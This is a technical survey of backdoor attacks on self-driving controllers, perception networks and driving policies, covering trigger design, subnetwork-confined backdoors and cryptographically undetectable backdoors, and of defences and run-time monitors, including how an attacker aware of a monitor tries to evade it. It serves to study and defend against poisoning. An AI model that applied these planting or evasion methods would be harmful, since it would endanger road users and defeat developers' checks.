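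The attacker does not have to drive perfectly. Random errors of up to 0.6 metres per second squared in the attacker's acceleration did not change the number of crashes, and errors of up to 1.0 reduced it by about 40%. The manoeuvre works as long as enough of its energy is at the chosen frequency. This tolerance could let ordinary drivers activate the backdoor by accident, because they also speed up and slow down rhythmically in stop-and-go traffic. The tests don't measure how often this would happen.

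For lane keeping, the trigger is a series of patches on the road that make the car misjudge the centre of the lane, first to one side and then to the other. The timing of these errors depends on the patch spacing and the car's speed, so the trigger works only at the right speed. Patches 40 metres apart produce a two-second cycle at 72 kilometres per hour and a four-second cycle at half that speed.

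The headline result of 62% for this attack is the share of the car's width that crossed the lane line at the worst moment, not a success rate. That was with a PID controller; with LQR it was 43%. A clean controller scored 0% because the researchers chose the strongest disturbance that would only just bring the clean car to the line, about 0.76 metres from the centre. These figures imply that the backdoored cars drifted about 1.65 metres with LQR and 2.05 metres with PID, which put the middle of the PID car in the next lane.

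The researchers also tried the cruise-control attack on two small robots driving at 1 metre per second. Varying the leading robot's speed by up to 0.25 metres per second caused a collision in half of the tests, and variations of 0.5 or 0.75 caused one in every test. Robots with clean controllers never collided. For many of the road attacks from 2022 onwards, researchers measured only wrong labels or sentences, so this test is stronger evidence that a backdoor can affect motion, though it was done at walking pace in a laboratory.

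### Testing and limiting the response

To test whether a developer would find the backdoor, BADControl used Acero, a program that searches for manoeuvres that make a self-driving car crash. Acero ran for more than 15 hours on each controller and found one crash with PID and none with LQR. At every moment, it chooses the action that brings a collision closest. The trigger has to open the gap before closing it quickly, so Acero tends to search in the wrong direction.

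A control engineer can run a simpler test by varying the speed of the car ahead, slowly at first and then faster and faster, and recording how much the following car overreacts at each rate. The invented controller with k_d = 0.15 would fail this test at once. Its car would also oscillate for half a minute after any sudden change in speed, which an engineer might notice without looking for a backdoor. The attack maximises a peak that control engineers routinely measure and normally try to keep low. The attack is therefore most dangerous for a developer who tunes controllers automatically and checks only whether they drive well on typical routes.

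The researchers propose two defences, both of which act while the controller is being tuned. The first is regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme settings:

| Controller | Peak amplification after the attack | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Cruise control, LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Lane keeping, PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 |

(The paper's test of different poisoning rates assigns the peak of 2.5 to the LQR lane keeper instead, so one of its tables may have the two lane-keeping rows the wrong way round.)

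In a PID controller, the penalty acts directly on the three numbers. In the LQR method, it acts on an intermediate step, and the rest of the calculation can still produce a sharp peak. This explains the failure in the second row. The table gives the lowest peak for any strength of penalty. A very strong penalty pushes all three PID numbers towards zero, and a controller that barely reacts to anything is safe from this attack but can't keep its distance. The results don't show how well the penalised controllers drove.

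The second defence, for LQR only, assumes that the true data lie somewhere close to the recorded data. It looks for the best controller whose peak stays below a limit γ for *every* dataset within that range:

$$\min_{K} L(K)\quad\text{such that}\quad \max_{\omega}|G_K(\omega)|\le\gamma\ \text{ for every } |\Delta_{ij}|\le\varepsilon$$

where K is the controller's settings, L(K) is its ordinary performance cost and ε is the largest change the developer expects in any data point. There are infinitely many such datasets, but a result from control theory, the matrix S-lemma, reduces them to a single condition that a computer can check. In the cruise-control test, the protected controller had almost the same frequency response as one tuned on clean data, even though the attacker had poisoned its data.

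Unlike most backdoor defences, this one doesn't have to find the poisoned examples or the trigger, and it comes with a proof. The proof holds only if the attacker's changes are no larger than ε and the car behaves roughly like the linear model. The proof also relies on these controllers being simple, so it doesn't carry over to a driving policy with millions of weights. None of the victims in the experiments had a separate emergency braking system, which could prevent some of the crashes whichever controller was in use.

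### One bad configuration among many

A "SuperNet" is a network that can change size while it runs. It contains many smaller subnetworks that share the same weights, up to 10¹⁹ in one common framework. A car might use a large, accurate subnetwork when it drives slowly through a storm and a small, fast one on a clear motorway. In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) hid a backdoor that works only while one chosen subnetwork is active.

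Shared weights make it difficult to confine a backdoor to one subnetwork. When the researchers trained an entire SuperNet on poisoned images, virtually every subnetwork learned the backdoor. Training only the chosen subnetwork on those images still left many others reacting to the trigger more than half the time, so a developer could have found the attack in almost any subnetwork they picked.

VillainNet also trains the other subnetworks to ignore the trigger. For the chosen subnetwork s* and another one s, picked at random, the loss is

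$$\delta(s^*,s)\;\ell\big(f_s(T(x)),\,a\big)+p\;\ell\big(f_{s^*}(T(x)),\,a^{\dagger}\big)$$

where T(x) is an image with the trigger, a is its correct label, a† is the attacker's label and p is a fixed weight, set to 3 in the main tests. The factor δ measures how different the two subnetworks are. The correction is therefore strongest for those least like the target, since near-identical subnetworks can hardly learn opposite responses. It works much like the near-miss drives of Chen and colleagues, with a wrong configuration in place of a wrong manoeuvre.

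One of the three versions of δ works the opposite way, because it is the share of weights that two subnetworks have in common and so is highest for the most similar ones. This version confined the backdoor best on average, which suggests that correcting similar subnetworks may matter more than the stated reasoning implies, but the result comes from only three runs.

### How much of VillainNet was about driving

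The experiments used two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and the German traffic-sign set that Wu and colleagues also used. The trigger was a coloured square added to 10% of the training images. On traffic signs, the attack succeeded in 75.0% to 99.3% of cases with one type of SuperNet and 94.7% to 99.6% with the other, depending on the chosen subnetwork. The abstract's figure of about 99% is near the top of the range. Accuracy on clean signs was about 94% to 96%, compared with 96% before the attack.

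The attack counted as successful when the network gave the wrong label to a picture of a sign. Oygenblik and colleagues did not connect the network to a planner or a simulated car, and the storm that selects the vulnerable subnetwork is an illustration they did not test. According to Georgia Tech's announcement, VillainNet is almost certain to succeed once triggered and gives attackers control of the vehicle, so that they could hold passengers hostage. The tests support the claim about success rates for images, but they did not cover control of a vehicle. Rain alone would also not trigger the tested attack, because the square has to be in the picture too. The classification results appear solid. In *VillainNet presented at CCS 25*, Oygenblik reports that the conference's reviewers of code and data awarded the work all three of their badges, including one for reproducible results.

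### Where the 66-fold cost comes from

Oygenblik and colleagues say that a developer would have to test 66 subnetworks on average to find the backdoor, so detection would take 66 times as much work. They got this figure by sampling 1,000 subnetworks in each of 12 versions of the attack and counting how many reacted unusually strongly to the trigger. If d of the 1,000 did so, a developer picking at random would need 1,000/d tests on average.

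The count ranged from 4 to 67, so the expected number of tests ranged from 15 to 250. The median is about 30, but two versions, at 167 and 250, raise the average to 66. A developer who wants to be sure needs more than the expected number. If 33 in 1,000 subnetworks reveal the attack, it takes 137 random tests to have a 99% chance of finding at least one.

The count also assumes that the developer already knows the trigger. A subnetwork was "detectable" if its attack success rate was more than two standard deviations above normal, which in some versions was a very low threshold. When the target was the largest subnetwork and δ measured the difference in the amount of computation, 66 of the 1,000 subnetworks exceeded the threshold, although none reacted to the trigger more than 8.5% of the time. A real detection method has to work without the trigger and would probably find nothing in most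 of those 66. For a developer who tests at random, 66 could be far too low.

A developer, however, can choose which subnetworks to test by using the same rule that the attacker in this scenario has studied, which selects a subnetwork for each driving condition. If the car uses ten configurations in practice, the developer can test those ten and ignore the rest of the 10¹⁹, because a backdoor in a configuration that the car never selects can do no harm. The amount of testing becomes a serious obstacle only when the software chooses freely among thousands of configurations as conditions change.

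## Why ordinary testing misses a dormant backdoor

Nobody can list every object and movement that a car may meet on the road, so ordinary testing samples these situations and judges the model by its average performance. This works for common faults but can miss a backdoor, which affects only the situations that the attacker chose.

### What a clean test measures

Suppose that a share q of the test scenes contain the trigger. The failure rate that the developer measures is

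$$F=(1-q)\,f_c+q\,f_t$$

where f_c is the failure rate without the trigger and f_t the rate with it. The attacker trained the model to keep f_c normal, and some poisoned models have even scored better than clean ones. If q is zero, f_t has no effect on the result, however large the test is.

Having the trigger in a very small share of test scenes barely helps to reveal the backdoor. In 10,000 scenes, a model with an ordinary failure rate of 2% fails about 200 times. If one scene contains the trigger, the expected total rises to 201, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 14 in either direction.

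A tester could search for the trigger deliberately, but would have to guess what kind it is, and a search for one kind would miss another, such as a red balloon. Suppose the tester guesses that the trigger is a movement by nearby cars, and each car has 20 possible starting positions, 10 speeds, 10 timings and 3 manoeuvres, or 6,000 options. Two cars then have 36 million combinations. At ten seconds each, testing them all would take about 11 years on one simulator running at normal speed, or four days on 1,000 simulators. With a third car, the 1,000 simulators would need 68 years.

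But many backdoors also react to patterns similar to their trigger, so the tester doesn't need an exact match. The policy that Chen and colleagues poisoned reacted to passing cars at almost any speed, so a tester could have tried one speed instead of ten. Negative training, which an attacker can use to prevent false activations, also makes this search harder.

### The chance of meeting a trigger by accident

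If a trigger appears in a share p of relevant events, the chance of meeting it at least once in n independent events is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

If a trigger appears in a fraction p of events, a test needs about 3/p events to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. The highest trigger frequency that Chen and colleagues found in recorded traffic was 0.13% of passing events, which would require about 2,300 events. A trigger that appears once in ten million events would require about 30 million.

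The table assumes, for illustration, that every car experiences 50 passing events a day:

| Trigger frequency | Events for a 95% chance | Time needed by 20 test cars | Accidental triggers among 1,000 customers' cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 2,300 | 2 days | 65 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days | 5 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 82 years | about 2 a year |

A very rare trigger would therefore escape any realistic road test, but a trigger at 0.13% would be a poor choice for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. It would be unlikely to activate by accident on one short drive, but a single car would meet it about once a fortnight, and cars in a large fleet would start swerving on the first day.

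The formula holds only if the events are independent, and in test drives they rarely are, because test cars often repeat the same routes at the same times of day. If 30 million passing events came in groups of 100 nearly identical ones, they would count as only about 300,000 independent events, and the chance of meeting the one-in-ten-million trigger would fall from 95% to 3%. The formula also requires p to be the trigger's frequency where the tests take place, so an attacker who knows that a company tests in a desert city could choose a trigger that involves snow.

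Meeting the trigger helps only if the car fails and an engineer traces the failure to its cause. If s is the share of triggers that cause a failure and d is the chance that someone traces it correctly, the chance of discovery becomes

$$P=1-(1-p\,s\,d)^n$$

If s is 90% and d is 5%, testers need about 51,000 events, rather than 2,300, for a 95% chance of discovering the 0.13% trigger. A low d is plausible because a triggered failure can look like an ordinary model error. Developers may still weaken a backdoor without recognising it if they add the failed scene to the training data with the correct action, which gives the model an example that contradicts the attacker's.

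### Simulation, road tests and incident logs

A simulator can run far more scenes than a test fleet. It can also repeat a scene with one thing changed, which makes it the best tool for checking a suspected trigger. If the test car swerves when two cars are ahead but not when either one is removed, the pair is probably the cause.

A simulator contains only what its developers put in. If its library has no delivery rider in yellow, even a billion simulated kilometres will never activate a backdoor triggered by one. Some simulators also skip the cameras and give the planner a list of nearby objects. Such a test can't activate a backdoor in the network that processes camera images, even if the object that triggers it is on the list.

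Road tests use real sensors and include things that nobody thought to simulate. If a fleet drives 10 million kilometres without an unexplained failure, its developer can say with 95% confidence that such failures occur less than once every 3.3 million kilometres on similar roads. This is very weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because an attacker can present a trigger that never occurs naturally. The result also applies only to the software that was tested. A retrained model could contain a new backdoor, so its developer can't simply add the old mileage to the new.

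Incident logs can help engineers investigate a backdoor only after it has caused a failure, because a dormant backdoor produces no incidents to log. If the log contains the raw sensor data, an engineer can replay it through the model and remove one object at a time to see which removal changes the model's action. A log may miss the start of a temporal trigger if it covers only the last second before a crash, or miss a visual trigger if it records only the detected objects. Logs from several crashes could reveal a shared feature, such as the same sign or arrangement of cars.

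### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that even a larger or cleverer test can't detect some backdoors. They considered a dishonest contractor who trains a classifier for a customer, and analysed two kinds of customer separately.

The first kind of customer can only feed the model inputs and look at its outputs. The contractor can hide a backdoor from this customer in any classifier with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The contractor adds a signature checker that runs alongside the classifier and treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier. To find an input that activates the backdoor, the customer would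 have to forge a signature.

The proof covers every test strategy that runs in a realistic amount of time, including one that chooses each query based on earlier answers. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. But a customer who can also read the model's weights may find the signature checker, which Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) describe in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* as easy to discover by inspection.

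The second kind of customer sees all the weights and the training data. For this case, Goldwasser and her co-authors proved undetectability only for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. The first kind uses random Fourier features:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here x is the input, and the numbers in g_i and b_i are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the weights w_i. The contractor picks a secret key k and draws each g_i so that g_i · k is close to a whole number plus a half, such as 2.5 or −1.5. Adding k to any input then reverses the sign of every cosine, because

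$$\cos\big(2\pi(z+\tfrac12)\big)=-\cos(2\pi z)$$

The whole sum changes sign, so the classifier gives the opposite answer. The contractor can run the agreed training program on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Anyone who could efficiently distinguish these numbers from untampered ones could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The proof for the second kind of network, which uses ReLU units, relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph (the planted clique problem).

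Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine version with ordinary scientific software. They ran statistical tests and found no difference between backdoored and clean models. This result is consistent with the theorem but adds little support for it, because a better test could exist if the lattice assumption were false.

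The cosine backdoor also has a practical weakness. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples that work better than the backdoor. The contractor's secret therefore gives little advantage over an ordinary attacker.

### Why the proofs do not settle the matter for cars

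The theorem for customers who can see the model's weights covers only networks with one hidden layer of random features. A driving policy has many layers, and training adjusts most of them. Several groups tried to close this gap in 2026, but each result has a limitation.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, edited the weights of trained image classifiers, including some that read German traffic signs. They proved that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights, if a standard problem called sparse PCA is as hard as researchers believe. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce the noisy copy. The attack also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a customer with a reliable benchmark could notice.

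Eggen and colleagues built a similar backdoor that strengthens a direction the network has already learned, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that theirs is undetectable in deep networks, provided the first layer is random and fixed and the later layers don't stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. Their backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, but it doesn't let the attacker choose a target action such as a left turn.

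The attacker in all these proofs controls the training run or the weights. Most of the driving attacks since 2022 needed only poisoned data, and Goldwasser and colleagues themselves thought that poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit for hidden rules that enter the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training on those examples is itself a way of learning the rule, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can reconstruct it by running the same training. A rule that is too hard to learn therefore can't be planted this way.

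This is of limited help to a tester, who first needs the labelled examples. For an attack like *Stop-and-Go*, that would mean about 800 examples of the trigger, and a developer who has collected those already knows about the backdoor. The proof also covers only reconstructing a rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that one exists. It excludes attacks that optimise the training inputs, such as IMPOSITION.

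On a real road, the attacker also has to contend with camera noise, which could easily spoil the precise input values that the signature backdoor needs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that error-correcting codes could make the backdoor less fragile, but they did not test this on a real system. A trigger that tolerates such variation is also easier for a tester to activate by accident.

The theorems rule out any general guarantee that testing will find every backdoor, but they don't show that the backdoors in driving experiments are undetectable.

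### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If a developer can't detect a backdoor, they may still be able to neutralise it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Suppose a model should compute a simple linear function f on numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. Instead of giving the model a suspicious input x, the user picks a random number u and calculates

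$$f(x)=f(x+u)-f(u)$$

The model receives only x + u and u, each of which is random on its own, so the attacker's trigger never reaches it. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, each attempt fails at most 2% of the time. A majority vote over five attempts, each with new random numbers, fails less than 0.01% of the time.

The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain simple yes-or-no functions. Driving is not known to be one of these tasks, and no one has a formula for calculating the right steering command on one street from the right commands on two random streets.

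Two proposals from the 2022 paper apply more widely but give less protection. The first adds random noise to each input several times and averages the answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the change the trigger makes, and noise strong enough to hide a balloon or a passing car would also hide pedestrians. The second makes the contractor prove that the training ran correctly. The customer would also have to control the random numbers used in training, and training run correctly on poisoned data would still pass the check.

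### What vehicle rules require

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers have to show through a safety case that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument backed by evidence.

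Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties under the rules: manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test environments and continuous monitoring of vehicles on the road, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data. In March 2026, while the rules were still being discussed, a co-chair of the group behind them said the drafts relied more on these duties than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

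None of these accounts mentions a test for poisoned training data. They are summaries and may omit details, but rules that avoid fixed test methods are unlikely to require one for such a specific threat. An auditor could still ask where the training data came from and who labelled it, since a safety case could reasonably cover the risk of poisoned data.

UN Regulation No. 155, the main cybersecurity rule for vehicles, predates most of the backdoor attacks on driving models. It requires manufacturers to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and to test their security measures. Its list of threats includes tampering with a vehicle's software and data but does not mention poisoned training data.

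The EU's AI Act of 2024 calls for measures to prevent and detect data poisoning in high-risk systems where appropriate. But vehicles fall under the EU's separate approval law, and future rules under that law need only take the Act's requirements into account. A manufacturer could therefore meet all three sets of rules without running a test designed to find a backdoor.

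## 2018 to 2026: methods for finding and removing backdoors

Even if a trigger never appears in testing, a developer can search for traces of the backdoor in the training data, inside the network, or in the network's response to altered inputs. The best-known methods come from image classification, where every picture has one correct label. Researchers have since adapted them for game-playing agents and robot arms, but few have tried them on driving models.

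### Outliers among the training examples

Tran, Li and Madry introduced spectral signatures in 2018. The developer runs all the training examples that share a label through the trained network and records the activity of a late layer. Poisoned examples often differ from clean ones there, because the network has learned to detect the trigger. If h_i is the activity for example i, h̄ is the average and v is the direction in which the activity varies most, each example gets the score

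$$s_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The developer deletes the examples with the highest scores and trains again.

Suppose that ten examples share the label "speed up", two of them are poisoned, and the layer has only two features:

| Examples | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 clean | 1 | −1 |
| 4 clean | −1 | −1 |
| 1 poisoned | 1 | 4 |
| 1 poisoned | −1 | 4 |

Both features average zero. Feature 1 has a variance of 1 and feature 2 a variance of 4, so v points along feature 2. The clean examples score 1 and the poisoned ones score 16, so the poisoned ones are easy to find. Suppose instead feature 1 depends on how heavy the traffic is and takes the values 3 and −3. Its variance is then 9, v points along feature 1, and all ten examples score 9. The trigger affects the network as before, but the test no longer detects it.

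Shifting a share e of the examples by a distance Δ adds e(1 − e)Δ² to the variance in that direction. In this example, that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 5², or 4. Only 2% of the states in Yu and Liu's highway data were poisoned, so the same shift would add about 0.5, too little to stand out even in the first case. Yu and Liu gave the tiny number of poisoned states as one reason why spectral signatures and activation clustering both failed on their attack.

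The method needs the training data, and a customer who receives a finished model doesn't have it. The developer also has to guess how many examples to delete.

### Removing idle units

In the same year, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed fine-pruning, which needs the model's weights and some clean data but not the original training set. The developer measures how active each unit is on clean inputs, removes the least active ones until accuracy begins to fall, and retrains the remaining network. Pruning works if the backdoor relies on units that clean inputs hardly use, like the trigger-only neurons that Gu and colleagues had found in their sign detector. An attacker can evade pruning by building the backdoor into units that clean inputs also activate, so the method needs the retraining step as well.

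In a driving network, units can also be idle because they respond to rare dangers. If a unit fires only when a child runs into the road, and this happens in one clean clip out of 10,000, its average activity is almost the same as a dormant backdoor unit's, so pruning could remove both.

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, tried fine-pruning on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Fine-pruning badly damaged the robots' ordinary performance, although some test runs were incomplete. One of the attacks they studied, INFUSE, places its backdoor in parts of the network that later training hardly changes, so it survives retraining on clean data.

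### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, searches for the trigger in a finished classifier. For each label y, the developer looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to every input:

$$\min_{m,\,q}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot q),\,y\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask m sets which pixels change, q gives their new values, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. Making a clean classifier label every sign as a speed-limit sign normally takes a large change to the images, while a backdoored one may need only a small square. If one label's mask is far smaller than the others, the developer suspects a backdoor.

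STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests inputs while the model is in use. It blends each input with several unrelated clean images and records the model's predictions. A normal prediction changes from blend to blend, but a trigger that remains visible keeps forcing the same output. STRIP measures this with the entropy

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to output k. With five possible actions, H is 0 if the model is certain of one of them and 2.3 if it rates all five equally. A low average over the blends suggests a trigger.

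In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) compared Neural Cleanse and STRIP on Atari agents, using the type of patch trigger that Kiourti and colleagues had used. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered step scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1. Neural Cleanse averaged 0.71 and STRIP averaged 0.90.

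Guo and Huang then replaced the learned backdoor with a hand-written rule that switches to a bad policy when the patch appears. The AUROC fell to 0.50 for a version of Neural Cleanse that doesn't need the weights, and to 0.48 for STRIP. They explain that the rule bypasses the policy's learned weights. STRIP's blending of inputs probably also alters the patch enough that an exact rule no longer recognises it.

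### Why driving breaks these assumptions

Neural Cleanse needs a list of possible outputs to compare. A traffic-sign classifier may have dozens of labels, but the policy in *Don't Watch Me* chooses among only five actions, too few to establish what a normal mask size is. Steering is a continuous number, so there is no list to compare. Messaoud and colleagues argued that the idea of a backdoor needs rethinking when a model outputs a path instead of a class. Their target path varied from scene to scene, so there was no single output to search for. Object detectors pose a related problem because, according to *ODPure* (2026), a backdoor can make them fail in more varied ways than a classifier, which can only choose a wrong label.

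The target action is also often correct when no trigger is present. Pasting the back of a lorry into the lane ahead should make any competent policy brake, whatever else is in the picture. Neural Cleanse would find this small pattern in a clean policy and report it as a trigger. STRIP could make the same mistake, since a nearby lorry would still be visible after blending and the policy would keep braking.

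A trigger that lasts several seconds makes the search much larger. The policy in *Don't Watch Me* receives up to 49 numbers at each step, so a ten-step trigger involves up to 490, and these must describe a path a car can drive. Blending two unrelated scenes doesn't help, because averaging the cars' positions can put a car where neither scene had one.

A developer looking for the *BadDreamer* backdoor might test the wrong model. The action module outputs the dangerous path but has no backdoor itself. The poisoned model is the world model, which outputs a video forecast, and there is no label to compare that forecast with. Shuai and colleagues assume that the developer checks forecast quality and driving on clean inputs, but doesn't exhaustively test how the forecasts respond to rare events. A useful test would have to run both models together and compare the forecast with what happened next.

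### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, left the policy unchanged and filtered its input. The defender collects states from an environment known to be clean and finds the d directions, u₁ to u_d, that account for nearly all their variation. These directions span the safe subspace E. Before each decision, the defender replaces the state s with its projection,

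$$\mathrm{Proj}_E(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}u_i\,(u_i\cdot s)$$

and the policy acts on that instead. A patch in a corner that is always black on clean screens lies outside E, so the projection removes it.

The guarantee is that the filtered policy performs within ε of the best one even when the trigger is present. The number of clean states this requires grows in proportion to

$$\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

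where D is the number of values in a state and γ is the discount on later rewards. If γ is 0.99 and the filtered policy may lose 10 points out of a possible 100, this is about a million clean states for each value in the state, ignoring constant factors. Far fewer may be enough in practice. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applied the same idea to software that manages radio networks and reported full recovery with only eight clean states.

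According to *ORAN-DEFEND*, the proof assumes that the backdoored policy responds smoothly to changes in its input, that the triggered states stay within a limited size, and that everything the trigger adds lies outside E. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) describes an attack that places its triggers outside E, where this defence would remove them.

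The trigger may depend on the history of observations, so the proof covers some temporal triggers, such as a patch that appears only after a certain sequence of events. The proof does not cover a trigger made of ordinary traffic. Suppose a state has three values: whether a car has passed on the left, whether one has passed on the right, and the brightness of a corner pixel. Clean drives contain the states (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so E includes every combination of the first two values. The projection turns a patch, (0, 0, 1), into (0, 0, 0), but leaves two passing cars, (1, 1, 0), unchanged. More clean data would not help, because the trigger is a sum of two ordinary states.

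### Recovering the trigger and retraining

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) returned to reconstructing the trigger but used the rewards to find it. An attacker usually attaches high rewards to the target action, which causes an anomaly in the network's estimate of future reward. BIRD searches for an input pattern that produces this anomaly, then retrains the policy to behave normally when the pattern is present. It needs a clean environment for the retraining and access to the network that estimates future reward, a network that policies trained by behaviour cloning don't have. BIRD was tested against three attacks in ten single-agent and multi-agent environments, but it has no guarantee comparable to the one for the projection.

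Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, compared these methods with a monitor of their own. The table gives average scores in the Atari game Breakout, where the trigger is a patch, and win rates in the blocking game from *BACKDOORL*, where the trigger is the opponent's behaviour:

| Defence | Breakout, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Blocking, no trigger | Blocking, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
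| None | 445 | 33 | 48.7% | 18.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 253 | 23 | – | – |
| STRIP | 477 | 445 | – | – |
| Projection (Bharti) | 212 | 221 | – | – |
| BIRD | 478 | 404 | 44.1% | 43.6% |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 | 518 | 51.0% | 47.8% |

The projection removed the patch's effect almost completely, since the agent scored about the same with the patch as without it. But it also halved the agent's ordinary score, and a car that drove half as well would be useless even if it were safe from triggers. The projection also increased the time needed to run 1,000 games from 14 minutes to 77.

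BIRD did better, and it worked even when the trigger was an opponent's movement. Of these tests, that one most closely resembles a manoeuvre by another car. The results come from a competing team that adapted the methods, so the original developers might have got better results.

### Monitoring actions at run time

Yinbo Yu, who had built the highway attack with Liu in 2022, led the work on BehaviorGuard. This monitor doesn't look for a trigger. It compares the probabilities that the policy gives to its possible actions with those recorded in clean runs:

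$$B_t=\frac12\sum_k\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Here p_{t,k} is the probability of action k at time t, and μ_k and σ_k are its mean and standard deviation in the clean runs. If B_t stays above the 95th percentile of its clean-run values for five steps in a row, the monitor replaces the policy's action half the time with one stored from normal play.

Yu and colleagues also tested harder attacks and measured recovery on a scale where 0 means no improvement and 1 means a return to clean performance:

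| Attack | BIRD | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with ordinary triggers | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| Attack with limited changes to the rewards | 0.64 | 1.09 |
| Patch that visits the four corners of the screen in turn | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Sequence of actions by several agents | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The last two triggers are temporal. BIRD removes less of the damage from the four-corner patch than from ordinary triggers, but still removes most of it. However, each part of that trigger is a visible patch, which makes it easier to reconstruct than a trigger made of two cars driving normally.

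BehaviorGuard's correction would be dangerous on the road because it picks the stored action by elapsed time, not by the situation. A car 40 seconds into a drive could receive the steering command from second 40 of a different drive. Yu and colleagues leave for future work both extending the correction to continuous actions and testing against attackers who know about the monitor.

In PolicyGuard, Guo and Huang fit a statistical model to the recent history of states and actions from 20,000 clean episodes. The model's uncertainty rises when behaviour differs from those episodes. To score the current step, PolicyGuard joins the history so far to the later parts of several clean episodes and averages the model's uncertainty, leaving out extreme values. It can do this before the episode ends and without access to the policy's weights.

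Its average AUROC was about 0.86, both for patch triggers and for triggers made of an opponent's actions. Guo and Huang report that detection stayed reliable for trigger actions lasting 5 to 20 steps, with scores above 0.85 in two games. But their main results show only 0.77 for one of those games, the ant race, so the two tests may have used different settings.

An AUROC of 0.86 would not be good enough for a car. In a separate test of a newer patch attack, PolicyGuard detected 75% to 80% of triggered steps and raised false alarms on about 10% of clean ones. At ten decisions per second, a car would get about one false alarm every second. If errors were independent, requiring five alarms in a row would reduce this to about one every three hours, but would detect only about a quarter of attacks within their first five steps. Errors in successive moments of a drive are rarely independent, so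 the actual false alarm rate would be higher.

### An attacker who knows about the monitor

Guo and Huang also gave the attacker access to their monitor. In two competitive games, the attacker added just enough noise to the victim's normal actions to keep the uncertainty at its normal level. The attacker then trained the victim to take these altered actions after a trigger.

The trigger had no effect at the usual poisoning rate of 20%, or at rates up to 40%. Above 40%, the attack began to work, but the victim played much worse without the trigger and the uncertainty rose well above normal. Guo and Huang conclude that an attacker can't achieve a strong effect while keeping clean performance good and uncertainty low.

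This is encouraging for games, where the victim has to make many bad moves to lose, but a car can crash after a much smaller departure from normal behaviour. In *BadDreamer*, the dangerous path was often just to keep driving. Because that is an ordinary action, a monitor would have to detect that it is wrong for the scene, and nobody has tested whether PolicyGuard can do this.

### Painting over the trigger

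The defence in *TrustVLA* tries to remove the trigger from the camera image while the robot is working. Fu and colleagues calculate a risk score R from the network's uncertainty about each part of the image, and set its limit τ using clean runs. If an image X exceeds the limit, the program hides small regions of it, one at a time, and looks for a region S that satisfies

$$R(M_S(X))\le\tau$$

where M_S(X) is the image with S hidden. It then fills in that region to match its surroundings and passes the repaired image to the robot. If no small region brings the score down, the system switches to a fail-safe mode.

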